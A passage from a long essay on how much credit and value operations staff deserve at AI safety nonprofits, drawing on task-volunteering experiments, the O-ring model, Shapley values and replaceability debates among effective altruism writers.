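Boyle's technicians were doing research, and their work produced the results that made him famous. They therefore had something to show for their work, unlike a guardian, whom people notice only when something goes wrong. Someone who operated Boyle's equipment and recorded the measurements would probably be a co-author today, and the nearest equivalent in an AI safety organization is a research engineer. The technicians' credit depended on Boyle, who chose whom to name. Historians have since paid more attention to technicians and instrument makers, which suggests that they were neglected partly because people hadn't looked for their contributions.

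Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park is a closer parallel to operations work. Edison employed several dozen men who built equipment, ran experiments and kept records. Sarah Jordan ran a boardinghouse for them, where she cooked with her daughter and a domestic servant. MATS's operations staff do similar work when they arrange housing and catering for its fellows.

A history of the lightbulb that leaves out the machinists is wrong about who made it. Leaving out Jordan is a smaller error, because she housed and fed the lightbulb's makers but didn't design any part of it herself. But a history of how the laboratory functioned would be incomplete without her. Operations staff can likewise have a strong claim to credit for an organization's success, even if they have little claim to credit for any one of its papers.

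### Who takes on the tasks that earn no credit

In a small organization, researchers do some of the operations work themselves, such as taking minutes, planning the retreat or showing a visitor around. *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) studied who ends up with tasks that help an organization but do little for the career of the person doing them.

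They first checked that academics agree on which tasks these are by asking 48 faculty members at Carnegie Mellon University how an assistant professor should spend 50 extra hours to improve their chance of promotion. About 90% ranked working on a paper and giving conference talks above serving on a curriculum committee or the faculty senate.

Babcock and colleagues then used data from a large public university, where the chair of the faculty senate had emailed 3,271 faculty members asking for committee volunteers. Most (92%) ignored the email. Among women, 7.0% volunteered, compared with 2.6% of men. Women were about a quarter of the faculty but held 37.5% of the committee seats.

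To test whether women just liked committee work more, the researchers ran experiments with a task that nobody could enjoy for its own sake. In the first, 150 students played ten rounds in anonymous groups of three. In each round, a group had two minutes for one member to click a button. If nobody clicked, all three got $1. If someone did, that person got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. Everyone therefore wanted somebody to click, but preferably somebody else. The students never found out who had clicked, so volunteers got no credit.

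Groups still found a volunteer 84% of the time, although two-thirds of the clicks came in the last two seconds. Over the ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times. Measures of altruism, agreeableness, conformity and attitudes to risk did not explain the difference.

The second experiment repeated the game with 117 students in single-sex rooms. The gap disappeared, and men and women both volunteered about 2.7 times. All-male groups found a volunteer in 80% of rounds and all-female groups in 81%. Men were evidently willing to volunteer when no women were present. Babcock and colleagues concluded that the original gap came mainly from people's beliefs about who would volunteer, not from different preferences.

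In the third experiment, with 80 students, a fourth person looked at photographs of the group and asked one member to click. This requester earned $2 if anyone clicked and $1 otherwise, which gave them a reason to pick whoever seemed most likely to agree. In mixed groups, requesters picked a given woman 39% of the time and a given man 27% of the time, and male and female requesters both picked women more often. Students volunteered 65.5% of the time when the requester had picked them, and 14% of the time otherwise. In a follow-up, *Gender Differences in the Allocation of Low-Promotability Tasks*, Babcock, Recalde and Vesterlund (2017) replicated the earlier findings and found no evidence that the prospect of a penalty for refusing widened the gap between men and women.

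Most of the participants were undergraduates playing for small sums, and none of the experiments involved people employed in operations. The results concern who takes on low-credit tasks, not why those tasks earn so little credit, so they don't show that operations gets little credit because women do it. But something similar could easily happen among the researchers at a safety nonprofit. When another retreat needs organizing, colleagues ask the person who usually agrees. By the end of the year, that person has written one paper fewer than everyone else and looks like a weaker researcher.

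Hiring operations staff can help with this, because planning a retreat counts toward an operations manager's promotion but takes a researcher away from the work that counts toward theirs. In terms of the game, hiring them raises the volunteer's payoff above $1.25. This only helps if whoever decides on promotions notices that the retreat went well.

### Credit for whoever is hardest to do without

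Some people think founders and researchers get more credit because they are harder to replace, and that this is fair. Hundreds of nutritionists could have planned a champion swimmer's meals, but only a handful of people could have won the races. A project might never have existed without its founder, or might have begun years later. A funder can be just as important if nobody else would have paid. Support staff may be essential, but it is often hard to tell whether someone else in the same job would have changed the outcome.

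Credit is partly a record of who did what, and that record doesn't depend on who else could have done the work, although it's reasonable to praise people more when they are harder to replace. Under ICMJE's criteria, someone who designs an experiment, helps to write the paper and takes responsibility for it is an author, even if fifty other people could have done the same. Many researchers would lose credit if it went only to people who were indispensable. When several research groups are close to the same discovery, for example, the group that publishes first still puts its names on the paper, even though another group could have made the discovery.

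The argument also relies on a comparison that is easier to make for founders, because people can say who started an organization, while an operations manager's value lies partly in disasters that never happened. Being unable to tell whether someone made a difference is not evidence that they made none, or that they made a large one. In the numerical example, the better manager was worth an extra $100,000 a year, but most ordinary managers also got through five years without a disaster, so an organization that treated every clean record as a sign of exceptional work would often be wrong.

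How easily an organization can replace its operations staff depends on the available candidates, and could well differ between a payroll officer and a chief of staff. If operations staff are easy to replace, founders may deserve most of the praise for what the organization achieves. That would still be a poor reason to leave an operations specialist who kept a study on schedule out of its acknowledgments, where a mention takes one line.

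Authorship differs from other kinds of credit because it makes people answerable for the work. An accountant who couldn't answer questions about an experiment shouldn't be an author of the paper, even if the accountant would be very hard to replace.

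## The argument that operations multiplies research output

People often argue that operations is undervalued because one good operations employee can raise the output of many researchers. Tanya Singh, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), made an early version of this argument in *Force Multiplication*, a 2018 talk. Singh took the term from military science, where a force multiplier is anything that makes a group dramatically more effective.

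The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers lose working time to tasks other than research.
2. Operations staff can recover some of that time.
3. Researchers spend the recovered time on research.
4. The research is valuable.

Singh's talk is mostly about the second premise. Singh recommends supporting a group by building systems that keep working as the organization grows and automating the tasks that interest nobody. Supporting one senior person starts with not making a mess of things, then involves learning what that person wants to know before making a decision, and may eventually lead to standing in for them. Singh thinks standing in for them frees the most "mind space", because other people start to accept the assistant's judgment in place of the boss's.

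### How much time one hire can free

The first three premises fit into a short formula:

research gained = number of researchers × share of their time lost × share of that loss recovered

Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers who each lose 15% of their time to tasks other than research, or three researcher-years a year in total. An operations hire who recovers two thirds of that time adds two researcher-years a year (20 × 0.15 × 2/3). At a nonprofit with four researchers, the same hire adds only 0.4.

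The nonprofit could instead spend the money on another researcher, who would also lose 15% of their time and so add 0.85 researcher-years. If the two hires cost the same, the operations hire is the better choice only if the organization has nine or more researchers.

Later operations hires add less, because the first has already dealt with most of the problem. If each one recovers two thirds of whatever loss remains, the gains shrink quickly:

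| | Time still lost before the hire | Researcher-years gained, 20 researchers | Researcher-years gained, 4 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hire | 15% | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Second hire | 5% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Third hire | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.04 |

After the first operations hire, another researcher would add 0.95 researcher-years, compared with 0.67 from a second operations hire. The second operations hire adds more only once there are about 29 researchers. These numbers are invented, but they fit 80,000 Hours' claim that operations becomes dramatically more important as a team grows from five people to more than 30. They also show how someone can call operations a multiplier and still agree that a particular nonprofit already has enough of it.

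The example depends on a demanding assumption, that one person can free two researcher-years in a year. An operations hire who takes over researchers' tasks and does them no faster can free at most one researcher-year, however many researchers there are. To free more, they have to do the tasks faster or make them unnecessary. An expense system that saves each researcher an hour a month saves 20 hours a month at the larger nonprofit and four at the smaller one, for about the same setup work, whereas fetching someone a laptop charger helps one person once. Most operations jobs include both building systems, which "multiplier" describes well, and running errands, which it describes poorly.

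### When one mistake spoils the whole project

The formula treats bad operations as a loss of hours. A stronger version of the argument is that a single failure can destroy the value of everyone else's work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents a model of such cases. The model is named after the space shuttle Challenger's O-rings, one type of part among thousands of components, whose failure caused the shuttle to explode.

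In the model, a product requires several tasks, and the quality of the work on each one multiplies the value of the whole. Leaving out Kremer's terms for capital and the number of tasks, the formula is:

expected value = maximum value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker performs the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or someone whose work always reduces the product's value by 5%.

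Suppose a study would be worth $1 million if everything went right. It needs a good design, competent experiments, a sound analysis, a legal agreement with an AI company and secure handling of the company's confidential information. If the quality of each is 0.95, the study's expected value is about $774,000 ($1 million × 0.95⁵). If the quality of security falls to 0.5, the expected value falls to about $407,000, even though the researchers' work is just as good. Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers can't replace a good one, so hiring a second careless security specialist wouldn't help.

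In this model, good operations work is worth more alongside good research. Restoring security from 0.5 to 0.95 adds about $367,000 to the study's value, but would add only about $108,000 if the other four tasks had a quality of 0.7. Kremer suggests this is one reason secretaries at investment banks and major law firms earn more than those at retail banks and local law offices. Kremer also considers work done in stages, where a late mistake is worse because it destroys more finished work. A flaw in the legal agreement could therefore do far more damage in the week of publication than before the first experiment.

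However, operations and research count equally in the model. Raising the quality of the analysis from 0.5 to 0.95 would add just as much as doing the same for security. An extra percentage point of quality helps most on the weakest task, which in research may well be the idea. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance of a good idea doubles a study's expected value, while going from 98% to 100% reliability in payroll adds about 2%. The model therefore supports fixing bad operations much more strongly than perfecting operations that already work.

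Many operations tasks also don't fit the O-ring model. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones contrasts O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers provide as much effective labor as one excellent worker. Filing receipts and restocking the kitchen seem foolproof. A late salary payment is annoying, but it doesn't invalidate an experiment, and someone can correct it the next day. The O-ring model seems to fit best where mistakes are hard to reverse, as with computer security, some visa applications and legal agreements.

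### Attempts to measure the effect

The obvious test would be to give extra operations staff to some research teams, chosen at random, and compare their output with that of the other teams. Nobody seems to have done this in AI safety, so the evidence consists of guesses from people in the field and better data from other kinds of work.

One of the guesses comes from Jonathan Michel, who managed Trajan House, an Oxford building where around 80 people worked, most of them for organizations connected to effective altruism (*My Job*, 2022). A survey asked them how many extra productive hours a week they got from working in the building, and the 50 responses averaged 5.9 hours. Michel multiplied this by the number of regular users to get more than 400 hours a week. At $50 an hour, which Michel considered much too low, that comes to over $1 million a year.

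Michel estimated that the office had between 50 and 80 regular users, and it takes about 68 to reach 400 hours a week. With 50 users, the same method gives 295 hours a week and about $770,000 a year. A bigger problem is that the survey was about the building rather than its manager. Michel spent about 40% of the time improving the office, such as by finding a new caterer and dealing with the cafeteria's acoustics, and another 20% on direct requests. But users also benefited from the desks, the university's reception staff and one another's company, most of which they would have had under a mediocre manager. The survey question also didn't specify whether to compare the office with working at home or with another office.

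Michel was recruiting a successor and warned readers about the bias this creates. But the job looks worthwhile even if the estimate is far too high. If Michel was responsible for only a tenth of the 400 hours a week, that is still 40 hours, or about one additional full-time worker.

A more ambitious estimate appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2022. Its author wrote to 75 people at organizations that 80,000 Hours recommended and to 259 members of an online forecasting group. The author asked how the marginal cost-effectiveness of operations management positions compared with that of all positions, both at the respondent's own organization and across effective altruism. Respondents could, for example, imagine that a random operations manager worked one hour less and divide the lost impact by that person's hourly pay. They would then compare the result with the same calculation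 for a random employee of any kind.

A ratio above 1 means that a dollar spent on operations management achieves more than a dollar spent on the average position. The ratio is close to the test for undervaluation in pay, since it shows whether the same marginal value earns less in operations than elsewhere, but it compares operations with all jobs rather than with research alone.

The author received 11 estimates, most of them ranges, and combined them by taking the median. The resulting ratio averaged about 4.5, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 13. The middle half of the individual estimates' averages ran from about 7 to 30, but one was 136 and another was over 1,300. The combined average is lower than most of these because a small chance of a very large ratio raises an average much more than a median. Leaving out the two largest estimates would reduce the combined average to about 2.9.

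Eleven answers from more than 300 people are weak evidence for this, especially since those who think highly of operations may have been more likely to reply. The author did not define impact, and organizations disagree about whether operations includes fundraising and communications. The ratio also depends on pay. If operations managers earned half as much as the average employee, a ratio of 4.5 would mean that they achieved 2.25 times as much per hour. The author had expected a ratio close to 1, reasoning that organizations would move money toward whichever jobs did the most good per dollar. One reader suggested that the positions might be valuable but easy to fill.

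80,000 Hours asked two managers a similar question. Kyle Scott, who hired operations staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior operations hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI gave multimillion-dollar figures for excellent senior hires and said that a typical FHI project manager raised about $1 million a year in grants. 80,000 Hours calls these numbers highly approximate. Raising grants is also a different way to increase research output than freeing researchers' time, and the researchers funded by the grants presumably helped to win them.

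The best data on whether one person can multiply the output of others concern supervisors. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2014) studied 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large service company between 2006 and 2010. A computer timed every transaction, and workers changed bosses two or three times a year for reasons largely unrelated to how good they were. The study could therefore compare the same worker's speed under different bosses.

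Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised a team's output by about as much as adding a worker to a team of nine. About a quarter of a boss's effect on a worker remained a year after the worker left that boss. Lazear and colleagues also estimated that the average boss adds 1.75 times as much output as the average worker. This estimate is less solid than the comparison between bosses, because they had to assume that a boss at the 10th percentile was as productive as a worker at the 90th.

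These bosses mainly taught and motivated people who did the same short task all day. They seldom hired people or assigned tasks, and their job was not to relieve workers of paperwork. A research manager who helps fellows plan their projects has a roughly similar role, but someone who negotiates a lease does not. The study makes it plausible that one person can raise a whole team's output by a tenth, but it does not show whether operations staff do so.

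### What researchers lose and what they do with the time

The first premise is surely true to some extent, but the extent matters a great deal. Loma Linda University (2015) summarizes a national survey of American academics in which lead researchers estimated that 42% of their time on federally funded projects went to meeting requirements instead of active research. Writing proposals and reports took 23%, and administration before and after the award took the other 19%. An administrator can do much of the latter, but proposals and reports are harder to hand over because somebody has to explain the research.

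AI safety nonprofits are funded differently, and some of their researchers lose far less time. According to 80,000 Hours, MIRI's operations team made it possible for researchers there to spend more than 95% of their working time on research. This may show the team's value, but there is no figure for how much time the researchers spent on research before the team existed. It also left little time for another operations hire to recover. Even with 20 researchers, a 5% loss amounts to one researcher-year.

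How much time operations staff save depends partly on the researchers. Singh thinks the two groups need to agree on how much work operations will take on and how much researchers will cooperate. An expense system saves no time if researchers keep emailing photographs of their receipts. Operations staff can also create work. If they introduce a form that takes each person ten minutes to fill in, 20 researchers will spend more than three hours on it, even if it saves the finance team only one.

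The third premise, that time saved becomes research output, is the easiest to overlook. A researcher who gets back four hours a week may spend them on research, but may also spend them in more meetings or go home earlier. Leaving early might be good for the researcher and even for the research, but it should not enter the formula as four more hours of work. Something other than researchers' time may also limit the research. A team waiting for computing power, for example, may finish no sooner even if its members have their afternoons free.

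Some evidence comes from hospitals that have given doctors scribes to write up their notes. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* reports on a randomized trial in American veterans' hospitals. Compared with the control group, the cardiology clinics with scribes had about 8.5 more visits per full-time position, and the orthopedics clinics had 12.5 more. Productivity also rose on a standard measure of the amount of care provided. But the number of patients each doctor saw per day did not change in either specialty, so whether scribes increased output depends on the measure used.

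*Scribe Impacts on Provider Experience, Operations, and Teaching* compared an emergency department before and after it brought in scribes. Doctors said they used the time gained for patient care and, to a lesser degree, for teaching. The department recorded more care per patient, with only modest effects on how quickly patients moved through it. Researchers might likewise use time freed by operations staff to check results or help junior colleagues, which would be valuable but could be missed entirely by someone counting papers.

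The hours an operations hire saves researchers can also be worth more than average. A ten-minute question about insurance may break up an afternoon of concentrated work, and a researcher worried about a visa may spend little time on the application but find it hard to think about anything else. Singh's "mind space" refers to this kind of loss, which would not appear in a record of working hours. The formula can therefore understate the gain as well as overstate it.

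### Multiplying bad research

The argument must also account for the value of a researcher-year. If a year of research at one nonprofit is worth $200,000, an operations hire who frees two researcher-years adds $400,000. The same hire would add nothing by working equally well at a nonprofit whose research nobody uses.

The value of the extra research can also be negative, because some safety research may do harm. For example, a published test for a dangerous ability could help someone develop that ability. If each researcher-year at an organization does $100,000 of damage, an operations hire who frees up two researcher-years does $200,000 of damage. The multiplier argument therefore depends on the research being good. An average operations manager at an excellent organization will usually do more good than an excellent one at a bad organization, so people who want to help through operations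 have to judge the research before they take the job.

This makes it hard to defend a general claim about the value of operations. Researchers face the same problem, but they can often change direction if they decide a project is useless, while an operations manager can usually only persuade colleagues or leave. The exception is operations work that affects which research happens, such as recruitment or a budget process that shapes spending decisions.

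### Counting the same research twice

Even if all four premises are true, the value of the extra research isn't due to operations alone. In the example, 20 researchers produce 17 researcher-years of work without an operations hire and 19 with one, so two of those years depend on the hire. But 0.95 years also depend on each researcher, which adds up to 19 years for all 20. Crediting everyone with the work that depended on them gives a total of 21 years when only 19 were produced, because the two recovered years are credited to both the hire and the researchers.

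Sempere (2019) shows in *Shapley values* that this kind of counting can lead to bad decisions. For example, 20 people might each have a choice between joining a project worth 100 units, which needs all of them, and doing their own project worth 10. Each person would think that joining adds 100 units, because the joint project would fail without them. So all 20 would join and produce 100 units, when they would have produced 200 by working separately.

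Sempere's solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley invented to divide the gains from cooperation. If the members of a group join one at a time, a person's Shapley value is the amount they add to the output of those already there, averaged over all possible orders of joining. The shares add up to the total output, and people who make identical contributions get identical shares. In the project with 20 indispensable people, everyone's share is 5, so working alone for 10 rightly looks better.

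For the nonprofit, a researcher adds 0.85 years when arriving before the operations hire and 0.95 when arriving after. The two orders are equally likely, so each researcher's share is 0.90. The operations hire adds 0.1 years for each researcher already there, ten on average, so the hire's share is 1.0. The total is 20 × 0.90 + 1.0 = 19 years. The hire and the researchers split the recovered time equally, and the researchers keep credit for the work they could have done anyway.

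The hire's share would be much larger if the researchers could do nothing without operations. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, works through a similar case with a landowner and landless peasants. If the crop is proportional to the number of peasants working, the landowner's share is half the crop. By the same reasoning, an indispensable operations hire would get 9.5 of the 19 years. The right number depends on how well the researchers would manage alone, and 1.0 is more realistic than 9.5 for most jobs because researchers can book their own flights, if slowly. If several idle candidates could do the operations job equally well, each candidate's share would be smaller still.

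Shapley shares apply to harm too. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, where the first release does all the damage. None of them makes a difference, since the other nine would have released it anyway, but each gets a tenth of the blame. An operations manager at a harmful organization would also have a share in the harm, even if someone else would have run the payroll instead.

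The method's results depend awkwardly on how one counts the participants. Suppose recovering the two years required both a finance specialist and an office manager. Each of them then gets a third of the recovered time, and the researchers get the other third. Operations' share rises from 1.0 years to 1.33 because two people do the job instead of one. An organization that used Shapley values to set bonuses would first have to agree on how to count participants. It would also need to know what every possible combination of staff could achieve, which no organization knows.

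Shapley values are also better for dividing credit than for choosing whom to hire. One reader of Sempere's post pointed out that when other people have already committed, the best choice is the one that adds the most. Others replied that a careful Shapley calculation would treat those commitments as fixed and reach the same conclusion. Either way, a nonprofit that already employs 20 researchers should compare the two researcher-years it would gain from its first operations hire with the 0.85 it would gain from another researcher. The hire's share of 1.0 matters afterward, when the nonprofit divides credit for the extra work.

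## The objection that operations staff are easy to replace

A nonprofit's first operations hire can free two researcher-years of work each year compared with leaving the job unfilled, as in the example with 20 researchers. But if the runner-up would have freed 1.8 researcher-years, choosing the better candidate adds only 0.2.

An organization can depend completely on its operations even when the particular person in the job adds little over a replacement. Brad West made a version of this objection in a comment on Wildeford's 2024 post, arguing that someone who does no better than the person the employer would otherwise have hired has no real impact in the job, and that scarce skills seem more common in specialized research than in management or operations.

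### What one candidate adds over the next

The value of taking a job depends on what would have happened otherwise:

counterfactual value = hire's output − replacement's output + what the displaced candidate adds elsewhere

Suppose an operations manager would produce 100 units of value a year and the next-best candidate would produce 90. Ignoring for now what the displaced candidate would do instead, the manager adds 20 units over two years (200 − 180). But if the employer would have taken a year to find the other candidate, leaving the post empty meanwhile, the manager adds 110 (200 − 90), of which 90 come from avoiding the vacancy and only 20 from the difference in ability.

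The same reasoning applies to time saved for colleagues. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* imagined a lawyer who saves an organization four years of full-time paperwork every year. The post's author replied that the saved time counts only if the other candidates would not have saved it too.

The displaced candidate can make a large difference by working elsewhere. In the post's example, a software developer takes a job at one charity, so the runner-up goes to a second charity and replaces someone weaker, who moves to a third. Suppose the three jobs are equally important and four people could do them, producing 100, 90, 75 and 60 units a year. The best three would produce 265 units in total. Without the best candidate, the other three would produce 225. The best candidate therefore adds 40 units a year to the field, despite producing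 only 10 more than the runner-up.

This chain ends if the displaced candidate leaves the field. An accountant whom a safety nonprofit turns down may go back to a furniture company, where better accounts don't help AI safety. The last term in the formula is probably larger for soft ops, where more candidates want to stay in the field.

The formula also leaves out what the hire would have done instead, so someone choosing a career has to make the calculation for each option. An operations job that adds 20 is a good choice for someone who would have added 5 as a researcher, but not for someone who would have added 50.

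### How 80,000 Hours changed its view

Replaceability was one of the main ideas 80,000 Hours promoted when it started. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves far fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have performed most of the operations.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours gave replaceability less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. Being replaceable makes a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but that alone doesn't establish how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. 80,000 Hours gave three reasons to expect the remaining impact to be substantial: the employer might be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate might be much better than the next, and the person who would otherwise have got the job can do good somewhere else.

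It also objected to people using the argument to excuse harmful work, since shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. 80,000 Hours apologized for sometimes oversimplifying the idea, which it feared had discouraged people from taking jobs at high-impact organizations, including its own.

The revision concerned careers in general, so it doesn't show that operations jobs are hard to fill. But it does mean that someone who calls operations staff replaceable should be able to say what would happen if a particular candidate turned the job down. To find out, 80,000 Hours suggested asking the employer.

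### Rowe and Wildeford

Abraham Rowe was chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities for four years, while the number of staff within its legal umbrella grew from around 10 to over 100. In *Reflections on a decade of trying to have an impact* (August 2024), which reviews ten years of work, much of it on animal welfare, Rowe doubted that the operations work had much impact, because operations staff are "relatively easy to hire for compared to other roles". Rowe thought its main benefit was to give organizations some extra trusted capacity at critical times.

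At the end of the same month, Wildeford wrote that operations and management often have more impact than research, especially at the margin. Will Aldred, a reader, asked why two former colleagues had apparently reached opposite conclusions.

In reply, Rowe conceded that senior operations jobs are probably harder to fill, and that founding an organization or running its programs could do more good than many research jobs. Rowe also distinguished between concluding in hindsight that one had little impact and expecting operations careers to have little. But Rowe leaned toward the second view too, because so many operations jobs have plenty of qualified candidates. Rowe had hired for many operations jobs and Wildeford for many research jobs, so each might have been generalizing from the applicants they saw.

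Rowe and Wildeford were also partly talking about different jobs. When another reader, Rebecca, asked how program work differs from operations, Rowe defined operations as finance, human resources, legal and other back-office work, most of which is hard ops. Wildeford had written about "operations/management/doer" careers, and the post's personal example was Wildeford's own move from research into management, which Wildeford thought had probably produced at least a dozen additional researchers. Rebecca suspected there was no disagreement at all.

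That seems mostly right, since Rowe accepts the value of much of what Wildeford was defending. But they probably still disagree somewhat. Wildeford also complained about people with obvious operational strengths who refuse operations work, and that complaint doesn't seem limited to future managers. The two might well disagree about whether a promising young researcher should become a finance manager.

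One example in Rowe's review does not fit well with its conclusion about operations. Rowe served on a hiring committee that chose a researcher who, Rowe estimates, has 10 to 20 times the impact of the average researcher in effective altruist animal welfare, and of anyone the committee would otherwise have hired. Rowe lists this under research, but finding such people is also a recruiter's job, and a recruiter who did it even once a decade would be very hard to replace.

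### How many people could do the job

How easily operations staff can be replaced depends first on how many other people could do their jobs. In another comment on Wildeford's post, Chris Leong suggested that more people can do good operations work than useful AI safety research. One reason is that people who care more about another cause may still be happy to take an operations job in AI safety.

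Employers report that senior operations jobs are hard to fill. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys of AI safety organizations, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which the hardest positions to fill were chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior program or people managers. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on answers from 38 people running organizations in the field. They struggled to find great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety, but did not list researchers.

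*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organizations can usually fill finance and legal jobs from outside the field, but experienced heads of operations are scarce. Most candidates are either junior people who share the mission or senior people who don't. Without a good head of operations, an organization may be unable to take on more researchers.

Hard ops roles can also be difficult to fill. 80,000 Hours' older guide to operations mentions several organizations that struggled to hire a good bookkeeper, even though bookkeeping has a standard job title and clear steps.

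A shortage of successful applicants doesn't prove a shortage of capable people. An employer can receive hundreds of applications and still be dissatisfied. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, wrote in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) that success in these roles can be particularly hard to demonstrate. If an employer can't tell which people could do the job well, the post may stay empty as long as it would if there were none.

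The formula gives the same result whether the employer overlooked a good replacement or none existed. But what an organization should do depends heavily on which is true. If nobody can recognize good operations staff, training more of them won't help much, but better work tests might.

Low status could make operations staff harder to replace. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* includes jobs with little prestige or poor pay among those that perhaps nobody else would do. 80,000 Hours similarly wrote in 2017 that operations is somewhat unglamorous, so people who do it have more impact. This argument holds only if the lack of glamour keeps good candidates away, which seems more likely for unfilled chief of staff roles than for junior jobs with hundreds of applicants.

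### Whether operations staff must share the mission

A great many people are good at running an ordinary office, but an AI safety organization has far fewer candidates if it needs someone who also understands its mission and cares about it.

In the older guide, 80,000 Hours says that hiring operations staff who don't care about effective altruism usually doesn't work out, except for jobs such as accounting and legal advice. It says these people are much more likely to leave, find it harder to make decisions that depend on the organization's values, such as when to be frugal and when to pay for speed, and are less likely to become leaders. Carrick Flynn, who worked in operations at FHI, added that colleagues can't rely on the judgment of someone with different priorities without a lot of extra communication.

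A commenter in a 2018 forum discussion made the related point that staff who already know the field may need less supervision. This can change which candidate is the better hire. Suppose an outsider would produce 100 units of work a year but take up 15 units' worth of the director's time, while an insider would produce 90 and take up none. The insider would then add 90 units on net, compared with 85 for the outsider.

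According to the guide, outsiders are easier to hire when a job's steps are clear, when the person has little influence on the culture, and when the organization is large and established. GiveWell, which researches charities, regularly hires people who are less motivated by effective altruism. Some of the people 80,000 Hours interviewed for the guide considered fit with the movement less important than 80,000 Hours did, though all of them thought it useful.

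The newer 80,000 Hours guide emphasizes AI safety rather than effective altruism. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from a normal nonprofit, and a senior manager who finds this baffling will struggle to plan its growth. The guide contrasts MIRI, whose detailed view of the problem affects all its work, with CSET, a think tank that covers many research areas and has less of an institutional view. MIRI would presumably find it harder than CSET to hire senior operations staff from outside.

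Brad West thought employers should be more skeptical of requiring people to identify with effective altruism, because this could exclude good candidates and many people who don't identify with it could still support a particular organization's mission. Leong considered it invaluable for an organization to be focused rather than pulled in five directions. That worry applies much more to a chief operating officer than to a payroll officer, who has little influence over the organization's direction.

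Knowledge of AI safety, as distinct from commitment to it, may be fairly easy to acquire. Several respondents to the 2025 survey told 80,000 Hours that, outside technical research, talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience may need only a fellowship or a course from BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI safety. If they are right, many capable professionals could become plausible replacements after one such course or fellowship.

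Commitment is harder to teach and check, since an applicant who wants the job has reason to claim it. Yet in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said their main difficulty was finding people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. An employer that requires commitment for every job will find its operations staff hard to replace, but for some of those jobs, candidates will be scarce because of the requirement rather than the work.

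### Good operators and excellent ones

Even with many qualified applicants, the best one may be worth a lot more than the next. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told 80,000 Hours that people who are good at operations often "don't realize how few people have this skill". They assume anyone could do the job, so they see it as replaceable and slightly second-rate, which Bourgon considered very wrong. Caitlin Elizondo of the Centre for Effective Altruism suggested that this is because children grow up knowing how their grades compare with other people's, but nobody ranks them on their ability to organize things.

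This could well explain why some skilled people underrate themselves, but it doesn't show how rare such people are. Bourgon was also encouraging people to apply for these jobs. Rowe's view came partly from hiring for such jobs and seeing who applied, not only from finding the work easy. Bourgon's explanation may therefore not fully account for it, even if Rowe seems like the kind of operator Bourgon had in mind, one who is good at the work and doubts its importance.

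Joseph Lemien, replying to Wildeford's post, suggested that the difference between good and excellent operations work is often small. Bad accounting leaves an organization not knowing how much money it has. Very good accounting gives it a clear picture of its finances, which is pleasant, but the benefit is smaller than the harm bad accounting does. Flynn also valued reliability, preferring ten slow, steady people to one fast worker who leaves tasks undone.

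In guardian work such as payroll, then, a reliable runner-up is a good replacement. The gap between the best candidate and the runner-up should be wider in jobs that involve designing systems or choosing people. A slightly better hiring process, unlike a slightly better chart of accounts, might change which 30 people work at an organization.

Lemien also pointed out that the difference is hard to estimate. An operations manager would have to guess how well a candidate they have never met would do in a job that is new to that candidate. Someone who did well at one organization might do badly at another. This makes both Rowe's doubts and Bourgon's confidence less reliable than they sound.

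### What leaders would pay to keep a recent hire

An employer's willingness to pay seems to offer a way around this problem. For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people, most of them at organizations connected to effective altruism. It asked how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or to anyone else, for three more years. The median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The averages were $1.2 million and $7.6 million, but removing a single outlier cut the senior average to $3.6 million.

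These figures combine operations with other kinds of work. 80,000 Hours believed that leaders would have given similar or higher figures for operations staff alone, but it checked this with only two managers.

It is also unclear whether the answers account for the possibility of hiring a replacement. 80,000 Hours says they do, because it asked leaders to consider that they could hire someone else. But the question itself doesn't mention a replacement, and Rethink Priorities later described the figures from earlier surveys as not adjusting for replaceability. Respondents may have interpreted the question in different ways, especially as 80,000 Hours expected many of them to have answered quickly.

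A year later, 80,000 Hours published a clarification, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018). Readers had wondered why organizations that valued their staff so highly were turning away apparently qualified applicants. The main answer was that the survey concerned people who had already worked out well. A new hire takes a lot of senior staff's time, needs training, has to earn trust and may turn out to be a mistake. An organization with no good use for more donations might also name a huge sum for an employee it didn't value that highly. The person who wrote the question later thought that this framing was probably a mistake.

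Rethink Priorities asked better questions in 2024, when it surveyed 25 attendees of a meeting of leaders in the effective altruism community. It asked separately about losing the preferred candidate and about leaving a job unfilled. The averages were:

| | Hiring the second choice instead of the first | Not filling the job |
|---|---|---|
| Junior job | $88,737 | $272,222 |
| Senior job | $455,278 | $1,450,000 |

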